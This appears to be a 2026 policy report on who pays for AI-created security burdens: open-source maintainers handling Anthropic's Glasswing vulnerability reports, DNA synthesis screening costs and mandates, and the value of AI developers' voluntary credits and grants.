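VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) later put the number of repairs even lower. It counted only 217 fixes in the ledger, Anthropic's item-by-item record, and only 15 of those were new since September. But the ledger's "fixed" label is narrower than the dashboard's count of patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, treats the 217 as part of the dashboard's 629. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026), had noted 421 patches on the dashboard in September. By the dashboard's count,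 then, maintainers had released 208 more patches in two months, rather than 15. That is still slow compared with the nearly 12,000 candidates that Anthropic added over the same period.

VulnCheck also pointed to 1,654 duplicates and suggested that other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself had recorded twice. Maintainers are no better off under that definition, because Anthropic found that it had already sent many of the repeats.

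### Who checks the reports

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that having professionals check its reports kept Anthropic from sending maintainers more work than they could manage, but warned that the company might have to relax this requirement. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its 1,596 reports (71%) without an outside check, sometimes because maintainers preferred to receive everything at once. In November, the proportion was 63%.

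In October Anthropic launched a free scanner that open-source projects can ask to use. According to the company's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its staff and contractors could review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The scanner leaves much of that review to the maintainers who sign up, as Poireault described in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

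One of the projects that signed up was curl, a data transfer tool that much other software depends on. On 5 November the scanner sent it 45 vulnerability reports in a single email. Stenberg, who leads curl, gave his team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Five of the reports described vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 described ordinary bugs, and three described things that were not bugs. One had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

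Of these 45 reports, 41 identified something to fix. But maintainers have to treat a possible vulnerability as more urgent than an ordinary bug, so labeling bugs as vulnerabilities delays their other work. Claude often overstates severity. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

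Stenberg's team asked for the reports, so the burden fell on people who had agreed to it. He is now thinking of leaving the program if the findings stay this trivial. Most maintainers have less choice, because anyone with a capable model can send them a report. The Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week in 2024 and five to ten a day by March 2026, according to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* (2026). That increase came before Glasswing and had many sources, so Anthropic isn't solely responsible for it.

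The volume of reports has begun to weaken curl's defenses. Since 26 October, the project has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg attributes the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports, which has strained all the key maintainers. He hopes outsiders will help, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit each flaw before curl's users have the patch. Those users therefore bear some of the added risk, though they have no say in who sends reports.

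### What the repairs cost

Anthropic's counts don't include maintainers' hours, so any total requires assumptions. Christopher Robinson, the technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that a report becomes burdensome if it takes a maintainer two to eight unbudgeted hours. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, says evaluating a report takes hours to days (CNCF 2026). Suppose that assessing a report takes two to eight hours, that writing, testing and releasing a patch takes another 20, and that a skilled engineer's time is worth $100 an hour. The 20 hours and the $100 are assumptions without a source.

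Assessing a report then takes $200 to $800 of a maintainer's time, and a repair takes $2,000. Assessing all 5,087 reports would cost between $1.0 million and $4.1 million. If every report also needed a repair, the total would be $11.2 million to $14.2 million, or roughly 56 to 71 people working for a year. Many of curl's bugs probably took much less than 20 hours to repair, so the true total may be well below this. For comparison, Anthropic had given open-source security organizations $4 million in cash through Glasswing, in addition to model credits, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

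If the "several dozen" findings in the OpenBSD scan numbered 40, each cost Anthropic about $500 to find. On the same assumptions, each would cost a maintainer $2,200 to $2,800 to fix, about four to six times as much. But Help Net Security estimates that a vulnerability worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars to find, because many runs turn up nothing useful. On that estimate, discovery costs about as much as repair, before counting what Anthropic pays its outside firms. This weakens the claim that AI has made discovery almost free while repair stays expensive. On either estimate, Anthropic chooses how much to spend on discovery, while volunteer maintainers bear repair costs they didn't choose.

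The bill could also grow, because Anthropic had not reported about 33,000 of its November candidates. If half of them needed the same work, they would add between $36 million and $46 million. Help Net Security relayed a caution that the firms probably did not review a random sample, so the share of real candidates among the rest may be lower than the 94% found among those reviewed.

Models could reduce the bill by writing the patches as well. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, reviewed tests by a team that had won a US government contest in automated repair. About 20% of the best system's patches passed every automated check but were still wrong, though the rate had improved quickly within a year. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested two models on six difficult flaws and found a low success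 rate. Developers have since released stronger models, but in November Stenberg still found that most fixes took human effort, though a few of the scanner's patches were almost exactly right. If better models cut repair time from 20 hours to five, the total cost for the 5,087 reports would fall to between $3.6 million and $6.6 million.

OpenSSF, the foundation where Robinson works, is more optimistic than many maintainers. Its *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) calls the problem "math, not magic" and describes it as manageable with the right practices. That is plausible for large projects with paid staff and automated testing, but even the maintainers of curl, one of the better-organized projects, are struggling.

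### The load on public agencies

Public agencies have to patch their own software, and some also coordinate everyone else's response. In the United States, CISA does much of this coordination, with a staff reduced by the 2025 cuts. The Atlantic Council says the US institutions that track vulnerabilities face historic backlogs with limited resources. Anthropic did not cause the cuts, and CISA might have struggled even without them. But they mean that each extra report takes time from a smaller team, which raises the report's social cost.

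Installing patches in a hurry can also do damage. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching. The government and the companies had no evidence that an attack had caused the outages or that they were connected, and Microsoft denied that AI was behind its own. The NSA's outage is still a clear example of a response cost, because the agency damaged its own service while trying to prevent an attack and taxpayers covered the loss.

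Agencies also have more attacks to deal with. In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

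### Whether the extra work is an externality

The flaws existed before the models did. Programmers introduced the OpenBSD flaw 27 years before Mythos Preview found it, and an attacker could have found it first. Anthropic helped the system's users by reporting it, and they paid nothing. In September, Anthropic's scanner also led to the discovery of one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, and Stenberg's team shortened its release schedule by two weeks to get the fix out. A charge on each report would discourage this kind of help.

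But the repairs are urgent because of AI. Suppose attackers could do $1 million of damage with an unknown flaw, and that without AI they have a 0.1% chance of finding it each year. The expected damage is $1,000 a year. Now suppose that once attackers have capable models, the chance rises to 1% and the expected damage to $10,000 a year. A repair costs $2,800, the upper figure from the earlier estimate, which is more than a year's expected damage without AI but less than a year's with it.

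If a maintainer repairs the flaw at once, AI costs society only the $2,800 repair, which prevents the extra $9,000 a year in expected damage. The repair also removes the original risk of $1,000 a year, so after about three years society is better off than if AI had never found the flaw. Carlini and colleagues similarly expect defenders to benefit more in the end, after a difficult transition. But if the repair takes seven months while attackers already have the models, the extra expected damage is $5,250, nearly twice the cost of the repair.

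Speed therefore matters more than the cost of the maintainer's time, and a developer that wants quick repairs has good reason to pay for them. In this example, users get a safer product, while the volunteer who does the work gives up 28 hours and is no better off. Open-source software had this public-goods problem long before AI, and AI makes it more expensive.

The share of the cost that Anthropic should bear depends on what would have happened without Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected models with similar skills to spread within six to 18 months, and they spread at least that quickly. By the summer, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and modify, and early research suggested that its cyber skills might match those of the leading American models. Had Anthropic never built Mythos Preview, most of the flaws would probably have needed urgent repair a few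 months later anyway. Charging Anthropic for the whole repair bill would therefore be too much, since its contribution was to bring the work forward. The case for charging all frontier developers together is stronger, though such a charge would still miss developers beyond the reach of the law.

Anthropic also used the time well in one respect, by keeping Mythos Preview from the public to give defenders a head start. The head start helped only if maintainers could fix the flaws before it ended. In June, the company released Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, when many of the flaws it had found in April and May were still within the usual 90-day period. Export controls then interrupted access for a time. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* (Todd, 2026) reported in October that the program had expanded further and been merged into three tiers of access for defenders. Anthropic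 publicly justified the June release by the model's safeguards, not the number of patches, so it didn't openly rely on the volunteers when it decided. But Glasswing was meant to make the world safer for such models, and in open-source software that depended on unpaid people working quickly.

Anthropic, which sends the reports, could avoid some of the burden on maintainers with little effort. Maintainers know best whether a bug is dangerous in the way people use their software, which outside checkers often can't judge from the code. But Anthropic is better placed to remove duplicates before sending reports, shorten the reports and lower its severity ratings. Stenberg complained in particular that the scanner's reports are long even when the problem is simple. By Coase's test of who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, Anthropic should do this work, even where the maintainers have agreed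 to receive everything.

### Attacks so far, and who bears the losses

There is less evidence of actual harm than one might expect from the number of flaws. VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found, and attackers had used only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But private disclosure is meant to keep that number low, by giving owners a chance to repair flaws before attackers use them. The count is also weak evidence of what attackers do with their own models, since they can look for other flaws. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as KIberblick noted, ended its review by advertising its products, which may explain the tone but doesn't make the counts wrong.

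*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) cites VulnCheck figures showing more than 100,000 vulnerabilities recorded across all software in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers used stayed near 1.4%, so they would have used about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. These counts are only a rough guide to harm, because one flaw in popular software can affect thousands of victims, while hundreds of others may affect almost nobody.

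In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Surnow expects the losses to fall hardest on small and foreign firms. Attackers who want large payments prefer rich targets, but rich targets can also afford the best protection. Only about 50 organizations had access to Mythos Preview in its first two months, and about 200 after the first expansion, most of them multinational companies. Even with access, a small firm might not be able to afford the computing and specialists. Surnow suggests that AI companies could scan smaller customers' systems as a service, without giving them the model.

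Under current law, the company that suffers an attack bears most of the losses. Equifax, a credit agency, paid at least $1.8 billion in immediate costs, legal settlements and court-ordered security improvements after a data breach revealed in 2017. Meanwhile, Surnow lists Anthropic among the likely winners, since demand for its products rose after Mythos Preview. Shares in several security firms also rose. A developer that gains from the remedy has less reason to reduce the threat than one that bears the losses.

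Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it would be a mistake to hand the response to the developers. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), they argue that restricting individual models can only buy time, so the lasting answer is investment in defense. AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but it is harder to make sure the patches work and to install them in power plants and water systems that are fragile, short-staffed and unable to shut down. Companies have their own reasons to invest, including public relations and the safety of software they use, but they want to limit their liability rather than protect the country as a whole.

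Their argument strengthens the case for public provision, since a utility would also have reason to distrust advice from a company that sells security tools, but it covers funding less fully. Ji and Lohn accept that AI companies bear some responsibility for threats their own products create, and they credit Glasswing with filling part of the gap left by cuts at agencies such as CISA. But they don't say how much the companies should contribute. A voluntary program can also end whenever its sponsor's priorities change, while an agency like CISA would still have to respond to requests for help.

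## DNA synthesis screening, a defense paid for by another industry

Laboratories send genetic sequences as text to companies that make the DNA and ship it back. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies, but someone could also use it to build a dangerous virus, so many suppliers screen orders before filling them. Unlike the volunteers who repair open-source software, these companies have customers and can try to recover the cost of screening through their prices.

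### How screening works

Software compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a skilled employee decides whether the order has a legitimate purpose. The supplier also verifies the customer's identity, employer and publications, and checks their name against sanctions lists. In 2009, more than a decade before AI chatbots came into wide use, several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common practices.

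No US law requires every DNA supplier to screen orders. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. The share of suppliers that don't screen may be higher, because a few large companies handle much of the market and are more likely to screen. The number of suppliers that don't screen matters more for security than the share of unscreened orders, since an attacker needs only one supplier that will fill the order. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (Institute for Progress, 2026) describes a model in which screening gives little protection until more than half of suppliers do it, and calls for over 80% to take part.

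### What it costs, and who pays

Software is the cheapest part of screening, since suppliers can use free tools, some of which charities fund, or buy commercial ones. Charities also helped start a group that has classified more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, because no government had issued a detailed enough standard. Members' dues now cover part of the group's costs.

Staff time costs more. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, the manual check equals 7% to 20% of the price and the AI-assisted check 0.6% to 1.7%.

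RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) gives the fullest estimate of the total. The table shows the average annual cost RAND expects from an EU-wide mandate over ten years. The ranges cover the middle 90% of its simulations.

| Cost | Who bears it at first | Average (€ million) | Range (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders and customers | DNA suppliers | 270 | 30–870 |
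| Extra paperwork | Universities and companies that buy DNA | 69 | 28–133 |
| Research delayed, changed, abandoned or moved abroad | Researchers and the wider economy | 310 | 10–1,080 |
| Enforcement by member states | Taxpayers | 17 | 10–27 |
| EU coordination | Taxpayers | 1.5 | 0.8–2.6 |

Taxpayers would bear less than 3% of the total cost of about €660 million. RAND does not estimate how much of their share suppliers would pass on to customers. If they passed on all of it, DNA orders would cost about 20% more. But DNA is usually less than 1% of a research budget, so research would cost at most 0.2% more.

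RAND considers its cost figures conservative. It assumes that reviewing a flagged order costs €100, while some companies put it at $20. The largest cost, lost research, depends partly on how often screening stops legitimate orders. RAND expects software to flag 0.5% to 4% of orders and reviewers to release 95% to 99% of those.

RAND estimates the benefits of a screening mandate at about €4.1 billion a year, roughly six times the cost. Most of the benefits come from a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic, and RAND assumes a 1% chance in 2027 of a biological event about as harmful as Covid-19. The mandate cost more than it saved in about 7% of RAND's simulations.

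The evidence also comes from a few connected sources. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA screening, paid for part of the RAND study, and its employees wrote the Institute for Progress report. RAND adapted its model from a British analysis that found £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent, so the two results are not independent. But if the benefits were only a third of RAND's estimate, they would still be about twice the cost.

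### Why careful suppliers lose business

A supplier that refuses a dangerous order protects everyone, but its customers don't get better DNA as a result. The Institute for Progress calls the benefit of screening "essentially a positive externality". It adds that suppliers see little risk in skipping the checks because no one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its manufacturer.

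Suppose two suppliers can each make a gene for $90 and sell it for $100. One checks new customers by hand, at $14.04 each, so it loses about $4 on a customer who orders once. If a customer places ten orders, the check costs $1.40 an order, which is still 14% of the profit. The supplier that doesn't check can keep that money or cut its price, and it can ship sooner.

This penalty grows as DNA gets cheaper, because the cost of a check doesn't fall with the price of the order. Diggans and Leproust, of Twist Bioscience, one of the largest suppliers, argued in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) that the economics strongly discouraged screening at companies with thin margins or few orders. Reviewing flagged sequences then generally took someone with a PhD in bioinformatics, a barrier that free software has since lowered. The penalty is also smaller for suppliers of long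 or unusually difficult sequences, who compete mainly on what they can make.

Conditions on public funding can offset part of the penalty. Institute for Progress interviewed a supplier in Germany that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy of 5 November 2026 that strengthens this incentive. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

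A supplier whose customers are all privately funded still has little reason to pay for screening. In RAND's model, an EU rule tied to research funding would stop about 6% of attacks, while a general mandate would stop about 35%. The American figures would differ, since more of the world's suppliers sell there and federal funding works differently, but a rule that covers only some buyers would have the same weakness.

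A general mandate removes the penalty by making every competitor bear the cost, and it could also lower that cost. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest expense was uncertainty about what counts as good enough screening.

### The June letter and the bills in Congress

In early June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening and recordkeeping. The other signatories included the heads of two DNA suppliers, Twist and Ansa Biotechnologies; Geoff Ralston, founder of the Safe AI Fund and a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator; and dozens of scientists and former security officials. The full text is in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis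 Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

The signatories call screening one of the "least disruptive biosecurity measures available", but they don't discuss what it costs or who should pay, and the AI companies offer no contribution. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the threat as one that the companies' own technology "has helped create". The signatories are more guarded. They describe the evidence on AI and present-day biological threats as mixed, and present screening as worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. The consortium's founding in 2009, before today's AI models, supports that second point, which is also the AI companies' best argument against paying the full cost of screening.

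The main bill is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January. It would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules requiring these sellers to screen sequences and verify customers. Auditors would test them at random intervals, and a court could order a company that broke the rules to pay up to $750,000, or an individual up to $500,000.

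Several provisions would hold down the cost of complying. Suppliers could offer faster reviews to universities with good records, skip customer checks for clearly harmless products, and ask the government for help with ambiguous results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write technical standards and conduct research on models that predict what a sequence does.

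Taxpayers would presumably fund that help, although the bill appropriates no money for it. The bill does not subsidize suppliers' own screening or require AI developers to contribute.

By mid-November neither this bill nor a similar one in the House had passed. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows the House bill, which dates from 31 August, at the committee stage as well. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the two merged and enacted early in the next Congress. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to start again.

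A narrower bill has advanced further in Congress. It would authorize $5 million a year for NIST's work on screening from 2027 to 2031, and it reached the Senate in July after passing the House, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

### Checking AI users as well as DNA customers

It would be fair to ask AI companies to screen their own users before they call on another industry to screen its customers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests AI models, points out that each company now decides largely on its own who gets access to advanced biological capabilities, with uneven results. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes a national standard that would keep those capabilities from unverified users by default.

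The AI companies' support for a DNA mandate strengthens this objection. A developer that makes biologists prove who they are may lose them to one that doesn't, just as a careful DNA supplier may lose customers to a less careful one. Anyone who thinks competition undermines voluntary screening of DNA orders has reason to expect it to undermine voluntary screening of AI users too.

However, checks by developers can't replace checks by DNA suppliers. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* predicts that some developers will publish language models with no safeguards, and reports that only 3% of biological design tools had safety measures in 2025. Once people can download a model, its developer can't verify who uses it. A DNA supplier can stop a dangerous order whether the buyer learned what to order from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. DNA screening is incomplete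 too, so both kinds of check are worth having. RAND expects most attacks to succeed even if screening is mandatory, mainly because attackers would order from suppliers abroad.

DNA suppliers and AI companies would be checking many of the same people, so they could share the work. The Institute for Progress proposes a credential that a researcher would earn once and use with every DNA supplier and AI platform, and Sentinel Bio is already supporting work on one. If a researcher used three suppliers and two AI platforms, separate manual checks at $14.04 each would cost $70.20. A single check would cost $14.04, and AI companies would have a reason to pay part of it.

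### Whether suppliers and their customers should bear the cost

There is a good case for leaving most of the cost with the DNA synthesis industry, as a mandate would. Only the supplier sees both the sequence and the customer in time to refuse the order, so by Coase's test it is well placed to prevent the harm cheaply. A mandate would also make the price of DNA reflect the risk of selling it, much as a corrective charge would. Most of this screening would be worth doing even if AI did not exist.

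The Institute for Progress compares the cost of screening with the $5.60 that US airline passengers pay for security on each one-way trip. The comparison shows that a small charge on every buyer can be affordable and need not favor careless competitors. It is less helpful for judging fairness, because airline passengers pay for safety on their own flights, while a laboratory that buys DNA is no safer from a pandemic than anyone else.

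Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks are among the bill's supporters, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, but their support does not settle the question of fairness either. A mandate would benefit companies that already screen by making their rivals bear the same cost. They could support it for that reason and still think that others should contribute. In 2019, Diggans and Leproust, who both signed the June letter, urged governments and other funders to finance a shared database of dangerous sequences and warned against treating DNA companies as the only barrier to misuse.

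Smaller suppliers might do worse, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. Hovde and colleagues doubt that a mandate would entrench the biggest companies, since the market is competitive, free tools exist and the rules could be lighter for start-ups that work closely with each customer. Their argument is convincing for software costs but less so for the cost of human review, which free tools reduce but don't eliminate. Many of the scientists who signed the letter buy synthetic DNA, so at least some of the customers who would pay higher prices have accepted the idea.

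The case for charging AI developers is strongest for the screening costs that AI adds, which appear to be modest. Most screening costs depend on how many people order DNA, not on how many AI models are available. The efficient charge for merely relying on screening is therefore close to zero, as with the vaccine design in the earlier example.

AI has added some work for the makers of screening software, who had to update it after a 2025 study led by Microsoft and published in *Science* found that some sequences redesigned with AI protein design tools could go undetected. Institute for Progress reports that the makers have patched the software, but not what the patches cost or who paid. Charities fund some screening tools and DNA suppliers buy others, so those two groups probably paid for much of the work, while Microsoft presumably paid its own researchers. Many protein design tools come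 from universities, so charging only companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would leave out some of the developers whose tools created this cost.

AI could also make suppliers more cautious. If they flagged 2% of orders instead of 1% because of AI-designed sequences, that would add an average of €1 to the cost of an order, at RAND's €100 per review. Working out how much of that euro each AI developer owed, and paying it to each supplier, could easily cost more than the euro.

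It would make more sense for developers to help pay for what all suppliers share, such as software updates, the list of dangerous sequences and tests of whether screening works. Much of this spending has to continue as design tools improve, and its funding is uncertain. Under the November policy, NIST's duties to write standards and test screening tools depend on available money. The $5 million a year in the House's bill is small compared with the €270 million that RAND expects European suppliers to spend, and a few large developers could match that $5 million voluntarily or through a levy. Like the flat fee in the worked example, a fixed contribution would not change a developer's safeguards, but it would relieve charities and taxpayers of a cost that grows partly because of AI.

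## What developers pay voluntarily

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation voluntarily promised contributions to cyber and biological defense with a face value of about $1.5 billion. Most of this is access to the companies' own models, and only a small part is money that a health agency or a volunteer maintainer could spend on something else.

### What the companies have promised

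Anthropic made its first large commitment in April with Project Glasswing, offering up to $100 million in credits for model use and donating $4 million in cash. Zemlin (2026), who heads the Linux Foundation, reports in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that $2.5 million went to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, an open-source security fund that Microsoft and Google started in 2022. The other $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which is using it for build systems, security processes and other shared infrastructure.

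In August Anthropic added a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, also in credits, for organizations that patch open-source software or automate patching. The company is starting with a few large pilot grants. It also set aside up to $15 million to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reported that California and Texas had already joined.

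OpenAI made the largest single promise, committing $1 billion in September to subsidized use of its Daybreak cyber models, along with training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water systems, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The company aims for them to use the full amount by early March 2027.

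Two other OpenAI programs offer help without a published price. Patch the Planet pairs open-source projects with security engineers, who review AI models' findings and help write patches, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits, which supplies the engineers, gives each selected project a week of one engineer's time. Rosalind Biodefense gives vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

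Both companies also support a new AI Biosecurity Lab in Britain, which will try to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million from the two companies. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models, but the Cabinet Office gives no monetary value for either contribution. Google is also one of the partners using Anthropic's model in Glasswing.

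In March, the OpenAI Foundation promised at least $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to Almeida (2026), but that covers medical research, economic opportunity and community programs as well as defense. Its resilience program covers biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, according to the Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*. The program's first grants total more than $130 million across all four areas, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), which cites Sam Altman.

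| Commitment | Amount | Form | Period | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Glasswing credits | Up to $100 million | Credits | The model's preview period | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, open-source donations | $4 million | Cash | One-off | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million | Cash | Two years | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits | None given | Anthropic |
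| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidized access, training and support | About six months | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, UK biosecurity lab | £100 million | Credits and access | None given | Goes to the lab |
| Anthropic, UK biosecurity lab | Up to £100 million | Credits, access and support | None given | Goes to the lab |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience grants | Over $130 million | Grants | First round | The foundation |

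The credits, access and support in the table come to roughly $1.4 billion, at about $1.33 to the pound. The cash and grants come to about $136 million, or 9% of the total. The share for defense is lower, because two of the foundation's four areas are not defenses against attack.

Little is publicly known about how much of this support has reached defenders. By August Anthropic had paid the $4 million, but it did not say how many Glasswing credits partners had used. OpenAI's deadline has not yet passed.

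### What a credit costs the company that gives it

A company values a credit at list price, the price an ordinary customer pays. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. These prices have to recover the cost of training the model, which Anthropic has already paid, and bring in a profit. Serving one more user costs only the extra computing and support.

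Suppose running a model costs the developer 30 cents for every dollar of use at list price. The figure is invented, since developers don't publish their costs in this form. A gift of $100 million in credits would then cost the developer $30 million, or $15 million if the recipients used only half of them, compared with $100 million for a cash gift of the same size.

The saving depends on spare computing capacity. If the company's chips are all busy, serving a defender for free means turning away a paying customer, and the gift may cost the company close to the full price. The company also loses a sale if the recipient would have bought the service anyway. JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, both Glasswing partners, could have paid. Credits for such companies can still speed up their repairs, but part of the gift only saves them money.

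List price can also overstate what a credit is worth to its recipient. OpenAI sells its standard Daybreak service to verified government bodies at half price, so a $1 million credit saves an eligible city $500,000.

The word "subsidized" makes OpenAI's $1 billion harder to interpret. If the company counts the discount as its contribution, defenders paying half price would have to spend $1 billion of their own money to receive the full amount. If most of the access is free, they would spend very little. OpenAI did not explain how it calculated the figure when it announced the program. Its earlier offer to water utilities that had come under attack was clearer. It included up to $1 million in free credits, plus access and technical help.

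Credits can also be worth more to a defender than their list price when they come with access to a model that is not on general sale. Mythos Preview was not, so even a hospital with plenty of cash could not have bought access to it.

However, maintainers' main shortage is time. Under the assumptions used earlier, assessing and repairing the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November would take $11.2 million to $14.2 million worth of maintainers' work. Credits help only with work that a model can do, while cash can pay a maintainer to take a month off from another job.

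Patch the Planet comes closer to meeting that need, but it is small. Saini's *Security and Vendor response*, written for the British open-source group OpenUK, counts more than 30 participating projects. Thirty weeks of an engineer's time, or 1,200 hours, would cost $120,000 at the earlier rate of $100 an hour. Even at $500 an hour, it would cost $600,000, or 0.06% of the amount OpenAI promised in September. Saini also credits an early five-day sprint with dozens of fixes that the projects accepted, so a small amount of skilled labor can produce many fixes.

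### Compared with public budgets

In the United States, Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about $2.9 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, before the cuts of 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received about $940 million for public health preparedness. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which helps companies develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, received about $1.8 billion, including the fund that buys finished products. These amounts total about $5.6 billion for the year.

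OpenAI's $1 billion equals about a third of what CISA received for a year, and OpenAI wants defenders to use it in six months. The cash and grants from all the companies and the foundation equal only about 2% of the three agencies' combined budgets, and some of that money will go abroad or to subjects other than defense.

Even a large credit can't pay for the respirators, vaccine production or spare grid equipment that Anthropic asked governments to provide. A model may help a scientist design a vaccine, but someone still has to run the trial, produce the doses and pay the nurses.

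In Britain, the companies' share of the new lab is larger than the government's. The Cabinet Office said the lab has up to £300 million in backing, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash. Salaries, buildings and laboratory equipment will therefore have to be funded mainly by the £100 million of public money or by the charitable donors the government hopes to attract. The government did not say what period its contribution covers. For comparison, it has also announced a £1 billion investment in a *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*.

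Britain spends far more than the United States on government testing of AI models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Britain had put £360 million into its AI Security Institute, while CAISI, the American counterpart, would receive about $10 million in 2026. One percent of OpenAI's September commitment would match CAISI's budget for the year if it were paid in cash. But CAISI tests OpenAI's models, so the money would have to go through a pooled fund like the one Anthropic suggested for evaluators.

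### Advantages of voluntary payment

A company can act as soon as it sees a problem. Anthropic launched Glasswing in April and was expanding it in early June. The Senate's DNA screening bill was still in committee ten months after it was introduced. Legislatures are slow partly for good reasons, such as hearing from the people who will have to pay, but the delay helps attackers.

Developers also know their models better than any agency does. They can show a water utility how to use a model on the utility's own code, notice where the model often makes mistakes, and change the product. OpenAI reported that some of the utilities it helped after the attacks fixed their systems without interrupting water service. Its second meeting with utilities in September drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia. In October, Anthropic (2026) promised to send engineers to work on site with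 operators of critical infrastructure.

The strongest argument for voluntary help is that developers control access to the most capable models. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the model's announcement. It could not have run those tests without the developer's agreement. A tax could have paid for more testers, but a legislature would have had to compel access separately.

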